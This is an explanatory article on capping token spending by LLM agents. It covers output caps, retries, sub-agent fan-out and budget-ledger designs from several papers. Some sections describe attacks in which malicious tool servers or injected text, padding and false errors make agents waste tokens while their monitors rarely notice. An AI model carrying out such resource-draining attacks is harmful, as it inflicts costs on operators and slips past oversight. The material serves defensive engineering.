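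The names of these settings invite confusion. OpenAI's original max_tokens limited both what the server generated and what the caller got back. With the o1 series the server began to generate more than it returned, so OpenAI required a new name, max_completion_tokens, as Atty of OpenAI explained in *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?*

Anthropic's *Extended thinking* calls the thinking budget "a target rather than a strict cap" and names max_tokens as the hard ceiling. OpenAI's reasoning-effort setting likewise only guides the model. Khan gets this backwards, describing such separate controls for reasoning as caps that the server enforces and recommending that operators rely on them first.

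A meter outside the vendor's servers can still miss hidden reasoning tokens. A gateway that estimates use from the length of the visible reply, for example, will count too little, and a cap on each reply can't correct the total. The user in *Gemini-3-flash-preview* reported a bill about 50 times higher than expected, and traced it to an outdated Google software library that did not report thinking tokens.

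Reasoning tokens also count toward the cap. OpenAI warns that a reply may reach its cap before any visible text appears, so the caller pays for the input and reasoning but receives no answer. It recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first. The bug-repair service's cap of 1,000 would be far too low for many reasoning models. Users have had this problem even after requesting little or no reasoning. In the forum thread *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, setting a cap made the model reason despite being told not to, until it used all the tokens and returned an empty answer.

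A Gemini user reported in *thinkingLevel* that a 42-token prompt, sent with thinking set to "low", produced 63,853 tokens of thinking and no answer. In two days, 36 calls reached a ceiling of between 60,000 and 65,000 tokens. Each call stayed within the ceiling, but together they used at least 2.16 million tokens.

### The cost of rereading

An output cap doesn't cover what the model reads. According to OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026), the input to a call includes the standing instructions, tool descriptions, any images or files, and the conversation history. Tool results become part of that history. A long test log uses no output tokens, but the model reads it on the next call and usually on every call after that.

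Suppose the first prompt has p tokens, each step adds a tokens to the history, and each reply has at most o tokens. Call number i then reads p + (i − 1)a tokens, and n calls together read

R(n) = np + a × n(n − 1)/2.

They write at most n × o tokens. Now give the bug-repair service a first prompt of 10,000 tokens and let each step add 2,000, made up of a 1,000-token reply and a tool result of the same length. The total for reading and writing is

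T(n) = 10,000n + 1,000n².

| Calls so far | Tokens read by the latest call | Tokens read in all | Tokens written in all | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| 10 | 28,000 | 190,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| 27 | 62,000 | 972,000 | 27,000 | 999,000 |
| 50 | 108,000 | 2,950,000 | 50,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 100 | 208,000 | 10,900,000 | 100,000 | 11,000,000 |

After 100 calls, the model has generated at most 100,000 tokens, which is within the cap, but it has processed 10.9 million input tokens, including the first tool result 99 times. The service's cumulative budget of one million tokens would stop the repair after 27 calls, because the 28th would bring the total to 1,064,000.

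Vendors charge less for text that a model has already processed. For Anthropic's models, Khan puts the price at a tenth of the usual rate. Of the 10.9 million tokens in the example, 208,000 are new and the rest are repeats. At that rate, reading them all costs as much as about 1.3 million ordinary input tokens. Even with the discount, the cost of rereading grows with the square of the number of calls.

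Hidden reasoning can also add to the history. In an ordinary conversation, OpenAI discards the reasoning from earlier steps, but during tool use it strongly recommends sending that reasoning back with the tool's result so the model can continue from it.

### Limits on the number of calls

The history cannot grow for ever, because it has to fit in the model's context window. If the window holds C tokens, then n calls use at most

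n × (C + o)

tokens in total. This bound needs no assumption about how fast the history grows, but it is finite only if n is.

With a window of 200,000 tokens, 100 calls may use up to 20.1 million tokens. If the operator moves the service to a newer model with a window of a million tokens and leaves the limit at 100 calls, the possible total rises to 100.1 million.

When a harness is about to fill the context window, it can replace the history with a summary, a step called compaction, so that the next calls read fewer tokens. But compaction can itself require a model call. Khan cites two reports of Claude Code compacting in a loop, and in one a user spent $235 in four days.

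Many agent frameworks (software kits for building agents) let the developer cap the number of rounds. Such a cap makes the total finite, but it is hard to choose one that usefully limits the number of tokens. To guarantee that an agent with a 200,000-token window stays within one million tokens, the operator would have to allow only four calls, since a fifth could bring the total to 1,005,000. The example repair could make 27 calls within the same budget. But if the operator allows 27 calls, an agent that loads large files early may use more than five million tokens.

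Khan tested several frameworks' caps against a two-cent budget, using an agent that kept retrying a failing step. Caps of 20 steps in LangGraph, five in CrewAI and four in AutoGen all let the agent exceed the budget in every one of 30 runs. In another test, with a budget of about half a cent, such caps let spending reach roughly 14 times the budget on an Anthropic model, which wrote longer replies than the others. The 30 runs provide little more evidence than one would, because Khan had set the models to answer almost identically each time. Khan also chose both the caps and the budgets. The tests still show how a developer can go wrong by treating a cap on rounds as a cap on spending, since the price of a round depends on the model and the length of the text.

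A time limit also restricts the number of calls. If a call and its tool run together take at least ten seconds, one agent can make at most 180 calls in half an hour. By the formula above, those calls would use 34.2 million tokens if the window is large enough for the history. The bug-repair service's half-hour limit therefore bounds the tokens of a single loop, at about 34 times the intended budget.

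According to an OpenAI help page, a single request to the company's older Chat Completions interface can return several completions, so an operator who counts calls also needs to fix the number of completions per call. Some tools that run on the vendor's servers cost extra. OpenAI's example is web search, which can add a charge for each search and for the tokens it involves.

### Tools that prolong the work

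A malicious tool can raise the number of calls while every reply stays within its token cap. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a malicious tool server that drew agents into long exchanges but still let them complete the user's task. They ran six models in a simulator on 464 queries from two tool-use benchmarks and capped each reply at 16,384 tokens.

With the ordinary tools, the models wrote between 87 and 1,298 tokens per query on average. With the malicious server, they wrote between 57,255 and 90,298, which is 3.5 to 5.5 times the cap on a single reply. The increase ranged from 65-fold to 658-fold, depending on the model and benchmark. In 76 to 96 per cent of queries, the attack worked and the model still completed the user's task, so a check on the final answer would not have revealed the attack. In one case, energy use rose from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours.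 Other work on the same machine ran at about half its normal speed.

The largest multiples are partly due to how little the models wrote without the attack. Zhou and colleagues selected queries that needed only one tool, and the 658-fold increase was from 87 tokens to 57,255. A bug repair that normally takes 30 calls has much less room to grow. The multiples also exclude the tokens the models read.

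In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar attack in a working installation of OpenClaw, a program for running agents with third-party add-ons. They used three commercial models at the vendors' real prices, and the median number of tokens read rose by 2.7 to 16.4 times. These figures are a better guide to what an operator might pay, because an ordinary OpenClaw request already carries long instructions, tool descriptions and history. Part of the increase came from rereading that material on every extra call.

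Zhou and colleagues also tried asking the model to watch for suspicious behaviour and asking other models to judge the record of the run, but these defences flagged fewer than 3 per cent of the attacks. Session-wide limits on tokens or tool calls did restrict usage, but the attack tended to use as much of the allowance as it could. A hostile tool can therefore raise typical usage to the maximum, which is a reason to set the maximum with care.

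### Retries at several layers

Software often repeats a failed request, and several layers may do this without regard to one another. The library that sends requests to the model may make up to four attempts. The harness may try a failed step four times, and the queue that hands out repair jobs may start a failed job four times. If the first model call never succeeds, the job makes

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

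attempts at it. In general, k layers with r attempts each make up to rᵏ. Nobody chose the number 64, and a developer who reads the code of any one layer will find a sensible limit of four.

Retries seldom multiply when faults are brief and independent. If one request in ten fails, all four of the library's attempts fail only once in 10,000 times, so the outer layers rarely need to retry. The full 64 attempts happen when the cause of the failure persists, as in a vendor outage. Every customer with similar settings then sends more requests too, which may slow the recovery.

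The number of tokens used depends on how the requests fail. A request that the server rejects may use none. A reply that reaches its output cap uses all of its allowance, and the same request with the same cap is likely to fail again, so a low cap meant to save tokens can increase their use. In the bug-repair service, 64 attempts at the first call would read 640,000 tokens and write 64,000, so a single step that never succeeds would use 70 per cent of the repair's budget.

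Retrying after a timeout is also risky because the earlier request may still be running. OpenAI's example program for controlling spending therefore turns off the library's automatic retries. It also treats a request with an unknown outcome as one that may have cost the full amount.

### Recursion, and a precedent in the cloud

A task can also start itself again. Suppose the bug-repair service posts a comment on the client's bug tracker when it finishes, and the tracker calls the service whenever someone comments on an open bug. The service's comment then starts a second repair, which ends with another comment. Each repair stays within its limits of a million tokens and half an hour, but no limit covers the total for the series.

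Cloud computing had this problem before AI agents did. Amazon's Lambda service runs a customer's function whenever a certain event occurs, such as a message arriving in a queue. Amazon limits each run to 15 minutes. But a function that mistakenly sends its result back to the queue it reads from will keep triggering itself. Each run may last only a fraction of a second, so the time limit never stops the loop, and the customer pays for every run.

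In July 2023 Amazon added a check for such loops to Lambda. Supported services pass a record of the chain along with each event. When one original event has led to about 16 runs of a function, Lambda stops the next one. At up to 15 minutes per run, this limits a chain that Lambda can follow to roughly four hours of running time. The check works only where the record travels with the event, so a loop that passes through an unsupported service can continue undetected. The bug tracker in the example would also lose the record, unless its comments identified the original task.

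A limit on the length of a chain also fails to cap the number of runs that branch from it. If every run triggered two more, a limit of 16 levels would still allow 65,535 runs.

### Sub-agents

Agents that can start sub-agents produce such trees on purpose. Sub-agents are useful because they can work on separate parts of a task at the same time, each with a short history of its own. If every agent may start b sub-agents, down to depth d below the first agent, the number of agents is at most

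1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ.

If each agent can start up to five sub-agents, to a depth of three, one task can involve 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. If each may use one million tokens, the task may use 156 million. A fourth level would raise the number of agents to 781. If either the depth or the number of sub-agents per agent is unlimited, the total number of agents has no maximum.

These agents may all run at once, so the half-hour limit on the repair does little to reduce the total. Linux avoids the equivalent problem with memory because a child control group's use also counts against its parent's limit. Per-agent token limits have no shared parent limit, so each new agent adds its own allowance to the total.

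The separate limits multiply. If each of the 156 agents is allowed 100 calls instead of a token budget, with a context window of 200,000 tokens, the task may use 3.1 billion tokens. Although that bound is finite, no operator would accept it as a budget. Most tasks would use a tiny fraction of it, but the limits don't ensure this. A useful bound requires a single count for the whole tree.

The count that vendors keep for a customer's project or account covers every call, including those from the customer's other tasks. OpenAI notes that its project spending limits can't show whether one task has enough budget left for its next request, and that they may not take effect immediately. The Gemini user in *thinkingLevel* had a monthly limit of 600 Singapore dollars and had spent 436 of it after four days. A single runaway repair could similarly stop the service for every client for the rest of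 the month.

### Khan's catalogue of overruns

Public reports show that such overruns do happen. Khan, an independent researcher, collected them from GitHub, the website where many software projects publish their code and discuss faults. The catalogue covers 2023 to April 2026 and has 110 entries from 21 projects:

- 63 confirmed overruns that users reported
- 28 cases in which a project's maintainers acknowledged a missing or broken control
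- 14 requests for a budget feature
- 5 borderline cases

Khan chose projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars. Each project also had to have either a setting for budgets, costs or tokens, or a report whose title mentioned runaway spending. Khan then searched for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept a report if it stated a financial loss or a multiplied token count, if it described a particular mechanism, or if a maintainer had accepted that the problem was general.

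Khan sorted the entries into eight groups by mechanism.

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 | 9 |
| Growth of the context | 13 | 7 |
| Storage amplification | 13 | 5 |
| No budget control available | 12 | 6 |
| Fan-out to sub-agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings silently dropped before they reached the model's vendor | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

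Retry loops, growing context and fan-out make up 51 of the 110 entries. A cap has no effect unless it reaches the server, and some entries describe settings that were dropped. In one entry, a user asked for a way to stop retries after a timeout because the framework ignored the existing setting for the number of retries.

The losses are mostly modest. The largest, about $2,150, came from one user of a program called Danswer and dominates the catalogue's total. The most extreme entry by token count involves a component that used a model to observe an agent's work. A single call could read up to two million tokens, so monitoring the agent was itself a major cost.

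The counts by mechanism are rough. When a second person sorted the entries independently, agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). However, another passage in the paper says that nobody repeated the sorting. Many entries, including the ignored retry setting, fit more than one group.

Agreement was much better (kappa 0.84) on a different set of labels: fixed bug, unfixed bug, feature request and maintainer's comment. This doesn't directly support the figure of 63, because Khan describes the division into confirmed overruns and other cases as a separate editorial grouping, which readers can't reproduce by filtering the published labels. It is safer to say that the catalogue contains several dozen reported overruns than to rely on the exact number.

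The catalogue shows that overruns recur in projects by different developers, but not how often they happen, because Khan selected projects partly for signs of the problem and nobody knows how many tasks ran without trouble. It also omits closed products and faults that users never reported publicly. Entries rose from 25 in 2024 to 52 in 2025, but far more people were using agents by then, so Khan rightly draws no trend from the increase.

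To check whether the first selection had biased the results, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without the budget keywords. Twelve had at least one report that seemed to qualify. One person sorted all the reports for this check, often from only the title and first comment. Even if every report is valid, the result shows only the share of projects with a known case, not how often such cases occur per task.

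Khan also found no case in which a framework prevented an overrun before a user paid for it. Developers often fixed the fault within a day or two of a report, but that was too late for that user. The absence of prevented cases is weaker evidence than it may appear, because people seldom file bug reports about limits that worked.

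## Ledgers that bound total use across calls and sub-agents

A single usage count for a whole tree of agents must be kept where every agent's calls pass, which for model calls is the gateway. If several agents draw on that count at the same moment, the gateway can let them exceed the limit even if its arithmetic is correct.

### Checking first and subtracting later

A simple gateway compares the remaining budget with the most that the next call could use, forwards the request if it fits, and subtracts the real use when the reply arrives. This works for one agent making one call at a time. But suppose the bug-repair service has 40,000 tokens left of its million, and its main agent starts eight sub-agents, each about to make a call that may use up to 30,000:

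1. The first request arrives. The gateway reads a balance of 40,000, finds that 30,000 fits and forwards the request.
2. The other seven requests arrive within the next second. No reply has come back yet, so the balance still reads 40,000, and the gateway forwards them all.
3. The replies arrive. The gateway subtracts up to 240,000 tokens, which leaves the balance as much as 200,000 below zero.

Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on the order of events. In much ordinary software, the fault rarely shows because the gap between the check and the subtraction lasts microseconds. But a model call lasts seconds or minutes, so almost any two agents working at the same time will run into it. If R tokens remain and n requests of up to q tokens each arrive before the first reply, with q no larger than R, total use can exceed the budget by up to nq − R tokens.

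A gateway that checks only whether past use has reached the budget, without estimating how much the next call will use, can let even a single agent overshoot. Khan tested two tools that tracked spending this way. Both let the agent exceed its budget in all 30 runs, because each admitted one call too many.

### Reserving before the call and settling after it

To prevent this, the gateway first subtracts the most that a call could use (the reservation). When the reply comes back, it replaces the reservation with the measured use and returns the rest (the settlement). The check and the subtraction must be atomic, meaning that no other request can come between them. A lock inside the gateway's program or a database transaction can ensure this.

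With 40,000 tokens left, the gateway now admits one of the eight calls and reserves 30,000 for it. That leaves 10,000, so it refuses the other seven. If the admitted call uses 12,000 tokens, the gateway returns 18,000 and the balance becomes 28,000. It still can't admit another call that may use 30,000, even though two more 12,000-token calls would fit, so guaranteeing that calls stay within the limit can leave part of the budget unused.

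The reason the method works takes only a few lines. Let S be the use settled so far, P the sum of open reservations and B the budget. The gateway admits a call with reservation q only if

S + P + q ≤ B.

When the call settles, its actual use c replaces q. As long as c ≤ q, settlement never raises S + P, so S never exceeds B, regardless of the number of agents or the order of their requests. Ethereum similarly charges for a transaction's full gas limit up front and refunds the payment for unused gas.

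An agent that is refused tokens should learn whether those tokens are reserved or already used. Reserved tokens may become available again within a minute, so waiting for them can make sense.

A large output cap can make the gateway refuse calls that would have fit within the budget. In the earlier example of a repair whose history grows by 2,000 tokens per step, the service could make 27 calls within its budget of one million tokens, with an output cap of 1,000. If the cap were the 25,000 tokens that OpenAI recommends for reasoning models, and replies still used only 1,000, the repair would have used 936,000 tokens after 26 calls. The 27th call has 62,000 input tokens, so the gateway would have to reserve 87,000, bringing the total to 1,023,000. It would refuse the call, although the actual total would have been 999,000.

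### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

A shared balance bounds total use, but it lets one busy sub-agent use nearly all of the budget. An operator can prevent this by dividing the budget beforehand. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan describe contracts that state an agent's task, tools, resource limits, time limit and conditions for success. An agent may issue contracts to sub-agents under a conservation rule that their budgets may not add up to more than its own.

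Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10 to 15 per cent of the budget for coordination and surprises. The parent can divide the rest equally, in proportion to each part's expected difficulty, or according to the sub-agents' requests. A sub-agent that finishes early returns its unused budget to a common pool.

If a repair has a budget of one million tokens, the main agent might keep 100,000 and give 300,000 to each of three sub-agents, which can divide their shares again. Since each agent can only divide what it has received, the whole tree stays within one million tokens, however deep or wide it grows. With separate allowances of a million each, the tree of 156 agents in the previous section could use 156 million. The main agent must also keep enough tokens for its own calls. If it gives away the full million, a final model call to combine the results will take the task over budget.

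The paper's motivating case, which it reports second-hand, dates from late 2025. Two agents in a team of four got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Any finite budget for the whole team would have ended the exchange.

### What the *Agent Contracts* experiments tested

Ye and Tan's best-known result comes from 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code, and a second tested it and either approved it or asked for a revision. Each problem was run once with a contract and once without.

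| | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | None | 50,000 |
| Most rounds of revision | 6 | 3 |
| Budget shown to the agents | No | Yes |
| Average tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

Token use fell by 90 per cent, and the success rate fell by 7.1 percentage points, or five problems out of 70. The drop in success was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss of about that size.

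The token limit probably caused none of the saving. With the contract, token use had a variance of 10.1 million. A single run above about 30,000 tokens would have raised the variance of the 70 runs above that, so no run can have come near the limit of 50,000. The saving must have come from the prompts, the limit on rounds and other differences between the two set-ups. Without the contract, the variance was 525 times as large, so some runs must have used far more than 50,000 tokens. A cap would have stopped those runs, but the experiment doesn't show how that would have affected the number of problems solved.

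A second experiment tested the conservation rule. An orchestrator divided at most 100,000 tokens among three agents that researched a topic, analysed the findings and wrote a report. *Agent Contracts* reports no violations of the rule across 50 topics. In the same experiment, however, one agent with a 40,000-token budget used 56,000 tokens before the software stopped it.

Both statements can be true because the software checked the sum of the budgets when the orchestrator handed them out, and an agent that later overspends doesn't change that sum. If the orchestrator had allocated all 100,000 tokens and the other two agents had used their full shares, the task would have used 116,000 tokens without breaking the conservation rule. The rule bounds real use only when combined with a reservation for every call.

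### The largest amount a call can use

Ye and Tan attribute the overrun to token use being known only after a call returns. They argue that a contract therefore cannot prevent a single large call from going over budget, and conclude that it is mainly useful for stopping the calls that follow.

The premise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow when the model server enforces an output cap. The gateway doesn't know what a call will use, but it can work out the most that the call could use. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, call this figure the request quote:

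q = I + δ + O.

Here, I is the number of input tokens in the finished request, O is the output cap, and δ is a margin for errors in counting. A request with 27,500 input tokens, a margin of 500 and an output cap of 16,000 has a quote of 44,000. If only 40,000 tokens are left, the gateway can refuse the request before it uses any tokens.

*Agent Contracts* lists token reservation among the features that model vendors would need to add for real-time enforcement. However, a gateway can keep reservations in its own ledger, and the vendor only has to provide a reliable output cap. The gateway also needs an input count that is never too low. Khan's software estimates input from the length of the request in bytes. This estimate had to be doubled for Anthropic's models because it was too low by a factor of 1.88 in the worst case, a request with deeply nested tool descriptions.

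Khan also compared this kind of refusal with the software released alongside *Agent Contracts*. The software's main wrapper failed with an internal error in every trial, so Khan used the underlying contract definitions and wrote separate code to enforce the cap. In a later test whose budget covered one call but not two, Khan's Rust program, a Python counter and Agent Contracts all allowed the first call and refused the second. Refusing before the call is therefore compatible with the contract idea, regardless of the paper's statements about single calls.

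### The ledger in *Bounded Autonomy*

Chen and colleagues designed their system to defend against attackers who plant text or errors in tool results to make an agent waste tokens. A trusted program, the host, divides each task into a fixed graph of subtasks before the agent starts. The agent can plan freely within a subtask, but it can't add new subtasks or declare one finished. The host checks whether a subtask is finished itself, for example by looking in a company's database to see whether the agent has changed a customer's order.

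All model and tool calls go through a gateway, which reserves the quote, forwards the request, settles the measured use and then checks the result before releasing it to the agent. The gateway's ledger always satisfies

H = S + P + A(subtasks) + A(free) + A(recovery),

where H is the cap for the whole task, S is settled use and P is the sum of reservations and charges whose outcome is still uncertain. The three A terms are unspent tokens: those granted to subtasks, those not yet granted, and those set aside for recovery after a failure.

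A bug repair with H = 1,000,000 might begin like this:

| Event | Settled | Reserved | Subtask | Free | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Host grants 300,000 to the first subtask | 0 | 0 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 100,000 |
| Gateway reserves 44,000 for a call | 0 | 44,000 | 256,000 | 600,000 | 100,000 |
| Call settles at 31,000 | 31,000 | 0 | 269,000 | 600,000 | 100,000 |
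| Subtask ends after using 180,000 in all | 180,000 | 0 | 0 | 720,000 | 100,000 |

Every row adds up to one million. Each event only moves tokens from one column to another, and no column can go below zero, so settled use can never exceed H.

Each subtask receives only one grant. The host keeps a record of it and issues no other, even if the agent restarts, changes its plan or renames the subtask. This prevents a replacement container from starting with a fresh count. If a grant doesn't fit the remaining budget, the host must refuse it rather than quietly shrink it or lower a call's output cap to make it fit.

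### A recovery pool that nobody can refill

When a subtask receives a one-time grant of tokens, an attack or a brief network fault may use it up, and ending the whole task then throws away good work. But if every failure brought a new grant, an attacker could obtain more tokens by causing failures.

Chen and colleagues therefore set aside part of H for recovery at the start, 10 per cent in their tests. All subtasks share this pool, and nothing can add to it. A task gets at most three recovery attempts, one at a time, whether or not they succeed. Before each attempt, the host settles what it can of the interrupted calls and checks which actions took place, so that the agent doesn't repeat a payment. It then rebuilds the agent's context from verified facts, leaving out suspect tool results.

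The guarantee assumes that nobody has broken into the host or the gateway and that the agent has no other way to reach the model. It also assumes that the model server enforces output caps and reports use accurately, and that the gateway counts input with the right tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). If a vendor's record shows more use than the quote, the gateway freezes the run and ends it, but the run may already have exceeded its bound. The system also depends on tasks whose subtasks the operator can list in advance and whose results software can verify. An order in a database fits this description well, but a bug repair fits only partly, since nobody may know at the start which parts of the program need changing.

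### Choosing the size of a grant

A grant has to be large enough for honest work, and measured use alone understates what honest work needs. If a run's calls have quotes q₁, q₂, … and real use c₁, c₂, …, the smallest starting balance with which it can finish is

Y = the largest value of c₁ + … + cⱼ₋₁ + qⱼ over all calls j.

By this measure, the 27-call repair with the large output cap needs a budget of 1,023,000 tokens, though it uses only 999,000. An operator who set the budget from past bills would cut the repair off just before it finished.

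Chen and colleagues estimate a grant from runs without attacks:

1. They calculate Y for every subtask in a set of training tasks and take the largest value in each task.
2. They take the 95th percentile of these values as a baseline.
3. They divide the tasks into five groups. For each group they calculate a baseline from the other four and record how far each task's demand lies above or below it.
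4. They rank these differences and add one from near the top of the ranking to the baseline.

The host takes the larger of the result and the quote for the subtask's first request, then adds 2 per cent. The same estimate applies to every subtask in a field such as retail or air travel, so easy subtasks receive far more than they need and return most of it.

Chen and colleagues say that this procedure does not guarantee coverage of future tasks, and small samples weaken it further. Step 4 ranks the differences from smallest to largest and uses the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, for n training tasks. With the 23 tasks in air travel, this is the largest difference. The smallest field had three training tasks, so the formula gives position four in a list of three. By the paper's rule, no estimate is available in that case, yet the paper reports results for the field. The rule also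 treats every failed training task as having infinite demand. In banking, the agents failed at least half of the test tasks, and if they failed a similar share of the training tasks, the rule would have produced an infinite grant. The paper doesn't explain how Chen and colleagues dealt with either problem.

These weaknesses affect how useful the system is, but not the bound on total use. A grant that is too small interrupts legitimate work, and one that is too large lets an attacker waste more, though it is still deducted from H.

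### How *Bounded Autonomy* performed under attack

Chen and colleagues ran 127 test tasks from a customer-service benchmark with two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The comparison system followed the same graph of subtasks but without the budgets, checks or recovery.

When there was no attack, the controls added little overhead. With Qwen, the system solved 76 per cent of tasks with or without the controls, which raised token use by 0.2 per cent. With DeepSeek, it solved 86 per cent with the controls and 83 per cent without them, and the controls reduced token use by 1.4 per cent. In individual fields, the change in success ranged from minus 5 to plus 10 percentage points. Air travel and banking had only 20 test tasks each, so one task there accounts for 5 points.

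The attacks added 128 KiB of misleading text to the agent's context up to four times, padded one tool result with up to 512 KiB of repetition, or returned up to four false timeout errors. The table gives average results for each attack at its strongest, without and then with the controls.

| Attack | Tokens, Qwen | Success, Qwen | Tokens, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading text | 274,700 → 212,800 | 57% → 43% | 221,000 → 189,000 |
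| Padded tool result | 912,800 → 211,000 | 3 points lower | 720,000 → 186,000 |
| False errors | 218,300 → 207,200 | 43% → 48% | 180,000 → 165,000 |

The controls worked very well against the padded result but saved only 5 to 8 per cent against the false errors. With misleading text, they saved about a fifth of Qwen's tokens, but Qwen solved a quarter fewer tasks. DeepSeek also solved fewer tasks with the controls when the misleading text or the false errors were strongest.

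Across all attack strengths, adding recovery to the controls raised the share of tasks Qwen solved from 21 to 58 per cent under misleading text, from 23 to 64 per cent under padding, and from 31 to 55 per cent under false errors. Recovery attempts rescued between 59 and 81 per cent of the subtasks that entered recovery, and used less than two-fifths of the recovery pool. An attacker could therefore easily halt a system that had the hard budgets but no recovery pool.

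These figures don't isolate the ledger's effect, because they measure the whole system, which also looks for repeated errors and replaces long histories with short summaries at the end of each subtask. Chen and colleagues give no value for H, so readers can't tell whether any run came close to it. The bound on total use depends on the algebra and the trust assumptions, and an average over test runs adds little support for either.

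### Charging every ancestor

With fixed slices, a sub-agent may run out of tokens while its sibling has some to spare. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that treats agents much as an operating system treats processes. It counts each use against the budgets of the agent that caused it and every agent above it. A sub-agent's call goes ahead only if it fits within all of those budgets.

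Linux handles the memory of nested control groups in a similar way. The children's limits can then add up to more than the parent's. For example, five sub-agents might each have a limit of 300,000 tokens under a parent with a limit of one million. Any of them may use its full 300,000, but the parent and its sub-agents can't use more than a million in total. This caps the task's total use and partly protects the other sub-agents from one that uses too much, without the operator having to guess the right share for each. But no sub-agent is guaranteed its 300,000 tokens, because the others may use up the parent's budget first.

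The budgets in Agent libOS cover model use, tool calls, bytes read and written, processor time and peak memory. It offers both a quick check that reserves nothing and a reservation that it writes to a database. The quick check can reject work that obviously won't fit, but on its own it would allow the race between the eight sub-agents.

Writing the reservation down matters when something crashes. Suppose the gateway reserves 30,000 tokens and then fails. After the restart it has to decide what to do with the reservation:

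- If the record shows that the request never left, the gateway can return all 30,000.
- If the request may have left, the vendor may have done the work and charged for it. Unless better information turns up, Agent libOS charges the full 30,000 and records the outcome as unknown. It doesn't send the request again automatically.

If the call used only 12,000 tokens, the task loses 18,000 it could have spent. Ten such calls would take 300,000 tokens from the budget, so an unreliable network can waste a good part of it. If the ledger instead assumed that a call with no reply used no tokens, an unreliable network could produce unlimited uncounted calls. Cancellations can cause the same uncertainty as crashes. Khan points out that when a caller cancels a reply partway through, the vendor's record of its use may never arrive.

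Zhang notes that Agent libOS counts one logical call even when lower-level software sends the request several times, so its figures may not match the number of requests sent or the amount billed. If a vendor charges for each attempt, the bill can exceed the total in the ledger. To prevent this, the operator can turn off the lower-level retries or make a separate reservation for each attempt.

### The race in a real program

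Khan built a small program to reproduce the race condition behind some of the sub-agent overruns in the catalogue. Three sub-agents shared a budget and called Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. A call actually cost 0.023 cents, and the program estimated it at 0.031 cents. Khan ran five versions of the program 30 times each.

| Version | Budget | Calls admitted | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
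| Python, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 |
| Python, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 |
| Rust, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

(The last version used a much shorter prompt, which explains its low spending.)

The version without a lock was an ordinary Python program that ran one piece of code at a time. While one sub-agent waited for its reply, the program switched to the next, which read the same outdated balance. The 30 runs were almost identical, as in Khan's tests of caps on rounds, so they show how the fault works but not how often it happens.

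The table also shows how much work each remedy allows. At a budget of 60, splitting gave each sub-agent 20, which was less than the estimate of 31, so none could make a call. The shared balance allowed one call. After that call settled, 37 units remained, enough for a second if a refused sub-agent had retried.

### Letting the compiler find the mistake

Locks work only if programmers remember to use them every time. Khan therefore wrote a library in Rust, whose compiler can enforce rules about which part of a program holds a value. In this library, a program can use each budget value only once. Spending from a budget replaces it with a smaller one, and splitting it replaces it with two parts. If a programmer copies a budget, spends it twice or keeps using it after splitting it among sub-agents, the program won't compile. Khan translated the faulty Python pattern into Rust in three ways, and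 the compiler rejected all three.

The compiler protects only the bookkeeping. An ordinary run-time calculation still enforces the cap, and the cap still depends on the estimate for each call. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same estimate did just as well. The protection also covers only one program, so an operator running several copies of the gateway needs a shared database that handles reservations atomically. Few developers could use the library as it stands, since none of the projects in Khan's catalogue is written in Rust.

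Khan connected the library to Rig, an existing Rust framework for agents. Four sub-agents shared a cap of 5 cents and spent 4 cents in total. The library served requests in the order they arrived, and the sub-agents completed 11, 6, 4 and 2 calls. The sub-agent that completed only two may have benefited little from the shared budget. Separate limits for each sub-agent under a common parent can prevent this kind of unfairness.

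### The cost of cautious estimates

Khan's default estimate typically reserved four to six times what a call actually cost. How much this matters depends on how many calls run at once. In a test with one agent and a cap of 5 cents, the library admitted 22 calls and refused the next 18, with 4.04 cents spent. The average call had cost about 0.18 cents, and the next reservation, at 5.64 times that, came to roughly 1.04 cents, more than the 0.96 cents remaining. Because settlement had returned the excess from every earlier reservation, the overestimate left about a fifth of the budget unused. With a cap of 50 cents, it would have left about a fiftieth.

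Reserving more tokens than a call needs delays agents more when they work in parallel. If the bug-repair service's calls use 50,000 tokens each, a budget of one million covers 20 of them. But if the gateway reserves 300,000 tokens for each call, only three can run at once, and the others have to wait even though the budget is large enough for them.

Better estimates reduce the delay, but getting them can add time to each call. A version of Khan's estimator that learned from earlier calls cut the median reservation to 2.11 times real cost. Asking the vendor's tokenizer for an exact input count brought the ratio close to 1 but added between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds to each call. For a repair with 27 calls, that is at most 46 seconds out of half an hour, which seems acceptable. The rougher estimate might be better for a service that answers customers in real time.

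### Spending caps on whole accounts

Vendors' spending limits are separate from all of these ledgers. An operator can usually set one for an account or for part of it, such as a project or workspace. Khan considers these limits stronger than anything in the operator's software, because a fault in that software can't bypass them. But they are much coarser, since they can't divide a budget among the agents in one task.

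If such a limit acts late, as OpenAI's project limits may, the overshoot is the rate of spending multiplied by the delay. A group of agents that spends $3 a minute would go $90 over a cap that acts half an hour late, so an operator who needs a firm limit has to set the cap that much lower.

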